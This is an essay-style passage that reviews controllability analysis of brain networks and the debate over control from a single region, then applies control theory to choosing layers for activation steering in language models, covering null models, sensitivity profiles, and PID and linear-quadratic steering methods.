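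When all connections are symmetric, both measures also have a simple relationship to connection strength:

$$\text{tr}\,W_i = 1 + \sum_k A_{ik}^2 + (A^4)_{ii} + \dots, \qquad \phi_i = 1 - \sum_k A_{ik}^2$$

Modal controllability equals one minus the sum of a node's squared connection weights, and average controllability starts from the same sum with a positive sign. So in almost any such network, strongly connected nodes tend to score high on average controllability and low on modal.

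### Hubs move the brain widely, but not precisely

Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015), in *Controllability of structural brain networks*, applied these measures to 234 brain regions, estimating the nerve fibers between them from scans of eight adults. The correlation with connection strength was 0.91 for average controllability and −0.99 for modal controllability. The results were nearly the same in 85 other people and in a map of macaque brain connections. Regions with high average controllability were most common in the default mode system, which is active at rest, and those with high modal controllability were most common in systems for demanding tasks.

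The correlation of −0.99 follows mostly from the formula for $\phi_i$, not from anything particular to the brain. The locations of the strongly connected regions are a real finding, but researchers could have identified them by adding up connections. The relationship also depends on the kind of network. *Controllability Analysis of Functional Brain Networks* (2020) used networks estimated from brain activity and a different definition of average controllability, and found a correlation of −0.72 between average controllability and the strength of directed influence between regions.

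A linear model might not describe the brain well, so Muldoon, Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated 83 brain regions as nonlinear oscillators in *Stimulation-based control of dynamic brain networks* (2016). They stimulated one region at a time and measured the average change in the correlations between all pairs of regions. Stimulating regions with high average controllability caused large changes across the whole network, while stimulating those with high modal controllability caused small, local changes. The linear measures therefore still worked in a nonlinear simulation. But the simulation used the same kind of fiber map as the measures, and a large change in the network isn't necessarily useful.

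Precise control may work better through nodes other than hubs. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu and colleagues (2011) looked for the smallest sets of nodes that could bring a network into any state. They found that these "driver nodes" tend not to be hubs. This may be because, as in the three-node example, a hub sends the same signal to all its neighbors and can't control them separately. Hubs can therefore be poor sites for changing one thing alone, even when they are good sites for changing many things at once.

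Evidence from real stimulation is limited. In *Network Controllability in the Inferior Frontal Gyrus Relates to Controlled Language Variability*, Medaglia, Harvey and colleagues (2018) used magnetic pulses to inhibit part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps people select words, in 19 healthy adults. Nine others received sham stimulation. Before and after, everyone completed sentences, named verbs that go with a noun, and read numbers aloud. The site's modal controllability was related to how strongly stimulation affected response times in both the word and number tasks. Its boundary controllability, the ability to couple or separate groups of regions, was related to the effects only in the word tasks.

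This experiment compares people at one site, so it doesn't show whether controllability predicts the best site. Modal controllability may also have been a proxy for connection strength, which is why *Brain Controllability* (Suweis, Tu and colleagues, 2019) calls for including simpler network measures in such analyses. More generally, *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* reports that the framework has so far had limited success in predicting the outcome of stimulation.

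### The dispute over control from a single region

Gu and colleagues also concluded that a single region could in theory control the whole brain, because the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue was above zero for every region. Its mean was $2.5 \times 10^{-23}$, while the largest eigenvalue was at least 1. They said that such control would be extremely hard in practice and that the smallest values were not reproducible between scans. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a value this small can't be distinguished from a rounding error.

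Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, repeated the analysis on four other sets of scans. None of the smallest eigenvalues was reliably above zero. For numerically reliable control, they needed input at 16 to 28% of the regions, with little difference between starting with the most connected regions, the least connected ones or a random selection. Randomly rewiring the networks did not change how either kind of controllability related to connection strength. We would expect this from the simplified formulas, which hold for any symmetric network.

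Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett replied that the criticism, if anything, strengthened their original conclusions. They attributed the confusion to numerical methods, which are unreliable for matrices like these, and relied instead on a theoretical approach developed in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* (Menara, Gu and colleagues, 2017). They also found that brain networks differed from random networks in their controllability.

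Suweis and colleagues, the critics, replied that the new method had shown only that one node could control one brain network, not that any node could control any brain network. They attributed the disagreement about random networks to the connection weights. Tu and colleagues had kept the weights of the real networks, while Pasqualetti and colleagues had drawn new ones. Suweis and colleagues could make differences between types of network appear or disappear by changing the distribution of weights.

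Both sides can be right about control from a single region, since a state can be reachable in theory but require impractically large inputs. For stimulation, the practical question matters more. The critics also point out that the hardest states to reach require inputs so large that the linear model no longer applies. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* instead considers control of only a few dimensions of activity, because the smallest eigenvalue has little practical value when inputs reach only a few nodes.

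### A layer is a moment, not a region

To apply the theory to a language model, suppose that we steer only the last token and that the changes are small. Let $\delta_k$ be the change in its residual stream after layer $k$, $U_k$ the slope of that layer's update, and $u_k$ the vector we add there. Then

$$\delta_k = (I + U_k)\,\delta_{k-1} + u_k$$

This has the same form as the network equation, with layer number in place of time and the entries of the stream in place of brain regions. Choosing a layer therefore means choosing when to intervene, and at each layer we can push all 4,096 entries at once. A stimulating coil, by contrast, can act at any time but reaches only a few regions. We therefore can't infer which layer is best from findings about brain hubs.

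The residual stream links every layer in a 32-layer model to the other 31, so all layers have the same number of connections. A layer could still serve as a control point because of what it computes.

Nor do layers necessarily differ in which states they can reach. A change at layer $\ell$ produces the final change

$$\delta_{L-1} = \Phi_\ell\, u_\ell, \qquad \Phi_\ell = (I + U_{L-1}) \cdots (I + U_{\ell+1})$$

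If $\Phi_\ell$ is invertible, we can produce any final change $d$ by adding $\Phi_\ell^{-1} d$. It is invertible unless some later layer cancels a direction exactly, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The least squared length needed is

$$\lVert \Phi_\ell^{-1} d \rVert^2 = d^\top (\Phi_\ell \Phi_\ell^\top)^{-1} d$$

so $\Phi_\ell \Phi_\ell^\top$ is the Gramian for steering at layer $\ell$. As in the brain, "reachable" may still mean "reachable only at an absurd price".

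In a hypothetical model whose residual stream has only two entries, later layers amplify the first entry and weaken the second. Changing the output by a given amount therefore takes a smaller change to the first entry than to the second.

| Layer steered | What later layers do to the two entries | Length needed to change entry 1 by 1 | Length needed to change entry 2 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | × 3 and × 0.1 | 0.33 | 10 |
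| Middle | × 1.5 and × 0.2 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Last | × 1 and × 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing entry 1 takes the least control effort at the early layer, while changing entry 2 takes the most there. Two concepts can therefore have different best layers even though every layer can reach every state.

At the last layer, any final state is easy to reach, because no later layer can weaken the added vector. Yet steering often fails there. One reason is that the experimenter may not know which vector to add. Control theory assumes that we can calculate $\Phi_\ell^{-1} d$, but most steering uses a difference of means, which may point in a different direction. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that trained vectors work at layers where extracted ones fail.

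Another reason is that we want to control behavior, such as the tone of a whole paragraph, rather than the final state of one token. Control theorists distinguish state controllability from output controllability, the ability to produce a desired output. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses this distinction for Mamba, a model that carries a running state from token to token. The time steps in that analysis are positions in the text, not layers, so its Gramian measures how much individual inputs influence the model and doesn't identify the best layer to steer.

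### What random vectors would do

The following derivation is an original analysis, not a published result. It asks how the effect of steering would vary with depth if steering vectors had no special relationship to the concept. Let $J_\ell$ be the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the model's output scores, and let $v$ be a random vector of length 1 with $d$ entries. The squared change in the output is approximately

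$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert^2 = v^\top J_\ell^\top J_\ell\, v$$

All directions are equally likely, so the entries of $v$ are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of $1/d$. Averaging over $v$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_\ell v \rVert^2 = \frac{\text{tr}(J_\ell^\top J_\ell)}{d} = \frac{\lVert J_\ell \rVert_F^2}{d}$$

where $\lVert J_\ell \rVert_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of all squared entries of $J_\ell$. If the vector has relative strength $\eta$ and the stream has length $r_\ell$, the expected squared change is

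$$\eta^2\, r_\ell^2\, \frac{\lVert J_\ell \rVert_F^2}{d}$$

This formula's profile over layers depends only on the model and the texts it is processing, so 20 random steering vectors would tend to share the same best layer. The profile is therefore a null model for claim (a), that unrelated concepts are best steered at neighboring layers. It is also the layer version of average controllability, since $\lVert J_\ell \rVert_F^2$ is the trace of the Gramian $J_\ell J_\ell^\top$ for the output scores.

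The average does not show which directions are hard to change. In the two-entry example, with the final stream as the output, random vectors of length 1 produce a mean squared change of 4.5 when added at the early layer, 1.1 at the middle layer and 1 at the last. The early layer has by far the highest average, but nearly all of its advantage comes from entry 1.

Real steering vectors are not random, so their effect has another factor. Let $g_\ell$ be the gradient of the score we want to raise, such as the log-odds of a positive word. Then

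$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, r_\ell\, \lVert g_\ell \rVert \cos\theta_\ell$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between the steering vector and the gradient. The product $r_\ell \lVert g_\ell \rVert$ is the score's sensitivity to a push at that layer, and the cosine measures how well the vector is aimed. With 4,096 entries, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.3 therefore has about 19 times the effect of a random one. Even so, if the cosine hardly varied with depth, the best layer would be the most sensitive one, and concepts whose scores had similar sensitivity profiles would share it.

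High sensitivity alone is a weak reason to prefer a layer. A layer that doubles the response to every vector also doubles the effect of errors in the vector and the unwanted changes in the text. Within the linear range, an experimenter could get the same result at another layer by doubling the coefficient. A layer offers an advantage if it produces more of the desired change for the same total disturbance. This depends on how accurately the vector points toward that change and on which directions the later layers amplify.

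Existing controls with random vectors don't show how much of the agreement between layers comes from sensitivity. In the experiments by Wang, Dang and colleagues and by Raj, random vectors had little average effect. But a random vector is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so the average would be near zero even at a very sensitive layer. To test the null model, researchers would need to measure the mean squared change in the output across many random vectors at every layer. They could then divide each concept's squared effect at a layer by that layer's mean. If the best layers still clustered, general sensitivity couldn't fully explain the clustering.

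### Three profiles that disagree

Without such a test, gradients give a rough idea of how sensitivity varies across layers. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) measured how the probability of the right word responds to changes in individual feed-forward neurons, using 1,000 factual prompts. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the average size of the gradient rose with depth. In Llama 2, it peaked in the middle layers, fell, and rose again in the last ones.

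In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity was nearly the same across layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute this to the residual stream, which carries a signal to later layers with little loss. Sensitivity varied far more with position in the text, falling by orders of magnitude within a few tokens of the target. They conclude that the choice of token matters more than the choice of layer.

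The Llama 2 profile would fit the idea that interventions work best in the middle layers because the output is most sensitive there, but the Llama 3.1 profile would not. If gradients are flat across layers, an intervention with a fixed coefficient should work about equally well at every layer, and one scaled to the residual stream's norm should work best in late layers, where the norm is largest. Raj's best layers in Llama 3.1 were 12 to 16, so something other than sensitivity would have to explain why these layers worked best.

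Neither measurement is quite what the null model requires. A neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w_i$ to the stream, so its gradient is $g_\ell \cdot w_i$. A layer whose neurons have long output vectors will therefore seem sensitive even if the stream is no more sensitive there than elsewhere. Tian and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the stream, but they were gradients of the final state's length. Final normalization largely removes that length before the model scores the next word, so a layer could strongly affect the length and hardly affect the text. They also rescaled the gradients within each sample.

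The two groups may therefore disagree because they measured different things, not because Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 differ. Computing $r_\ell \lVert J_\ell \rVert_F$ for the same prompts in several models would show which explanation is right. The norm can be estimated with random vectors, without computing the whole Jacobian.

Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. Zhao and colleagues found a nearly linear response for over 90% of neurons in six of seven models, and for 65% in Qwen2.5 7B. When they changed 4,096 neurons at once, predicted and actual changes still correlated at 0.7 or more, but the correlation was weaker than for small groups. So even an exact gradient profile might not predict where strong steering works best.

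### How far a layer's response depends on the text

A layer is a more reliable control site if it responds to a given vector in the same way whatever the text. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B. They computed each layer's Jacobian on 50 inputs and compared the directions it amplified most. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for related prompts, such as prompts about clouds.

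The middle layers evidently don't respond most uniformly, so uniformity doesn't explain why they are the best control points, if they are. They may do more processing that depends on the content, which would give a vector more opportunity to change the text but make its effect less predictable. However, the measurement covers one layer at a time, and small differences could accumulate or cancel over 20 layers.

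### Spreading a change over layers

Control theory suggests that steering many layers is often better than steering one. In brain research, *Optimal Trajectories of Brain State Transitions* (2016) argues for studying control from several regions, because controlling the brain from one region takes too much energy and time.

A short calculation shows when spreading helps. Suppose we want to raise a score by $s$ using vectors $u_\ell$ at several layers, and to keep their total squared length as small as possible. To first order, the effects add up, and the best solution is

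$$u_\ell = \frac{s\, g_\ell}{\sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2}, \qquad \sum_\ell \lVert u_\ell \rVert^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2}$$

Each layer gets a push proportional to its sensitivity. With 30 equally sensitive layers, each push is one-thirtieth as long as a single-layer push, so the sum of the lengths stays the same but the total squared length falls by a factor of 30. Smaller pushes keep each layer closer to the range where the linear formula holds. They still accumulate in the stream, so the late layers may receive almost as large a disturbance as before.

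Spreading the steering across layers helps much less if one layer dominates. With three layers whose sensitivities are 1, 3 and 1, producing a change of 1 takes a total squared length of 1/11 if the steering is spread across all three, compared with 1/9 if only the middle layer is steered. Measuring how much spreading helps can therefore test how narrow a control point is. Davarmanesh and colleagues' comparison of different sets of layers could have tested this if they had kept the total strength equal across the sets.

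Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, spread the change using PID control, a standard method in industrial machinery. They treat the difference of means at each layer as an error $r(k)$, the remaining distance between where the activations are and where they should be. Common steering methods then amount to proportional control, in which the correction is a multiple of the current error. Their method adds two terms:

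$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,[r(k) - r(k-1)]$$

Proportional control alone leaves some error if something keeps pushing the other way. Suppose each layer's correction removes a quarter of the error but the layer's own processing adds 0.1. The error settles at 0.4, where the two cancel. The integral term, which sums the error over earlier layers, keeps growing until the remaining error disappears, and the derivative term reduces overshooting. In Qwen2.5 3B and in an untrained Llama with 150 layers, the error leveled off above zero with proportional control and ended near zero with all three terms.

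Skifstad and colleagues object that this is not real feedback, because Nguyen, Vu and colleagues compute the corrections in advance instead of measuring the stream while the model writes. Their own method does measure it, using a linear-quadratic regulator, which minimizes a weighted sum of two penalties, one for missing the target and one for the size of the intervention. They calculate a matrix $K_k$ for each layer in advance, working backward from the last layer, and then add

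$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot h_k)\, K_k v_k$$

to the last token. Here $v_k$ is the difference of means scaled to length 1, $h_k$ is the current stream, and $\beta_k^*$ is the desired component along $v_k$. If the stream already has enough of the concept, the push is zero. The matrix turns the push away from $v_k$ when a different direction would have a better effect in later layers.

They tested how often models continued a prompt with toxic text. The table gives the percentages for some of the methods.

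| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| Proportional, computed in advance | 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.64 |
| PID, computed in advance | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID, measured during the run | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The two added PID terms made little difference here, although Nguyen, Vu and colleagues report consistent improvements in their own tests. Measuring the stream seems to have helped greatly in Qwen, but that version also uses a different target. The linear-quadratic method reduced toxicity most in all three models but had side effects. In Gemma, perplexity rose from 8.95 to 12.26, more than with any other method. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 14B toward truthfulness, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 78.8% to 71.7%.

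The linear-quadratic method works without anyone choosing a best layer, so its success is not evidence for a control point, but it could help find one. The regulator sets the push $u_k$ at each layer by taking the later layers into account. Researchers could plot the length of $u_k$ against depth for many unrelated concepts to see whether it peaks at the same layers. They would need to use the same penalties for every concept and set the targets relative to the stream's length, since either choice can change which layers get the largest pushes. They could also run the regulator with random vectors in place of $v_k$. If the random vectors produced a peak at the same layers as the concepts, the peak would reflect the model's general response or the penalties rather than something the concepts share.
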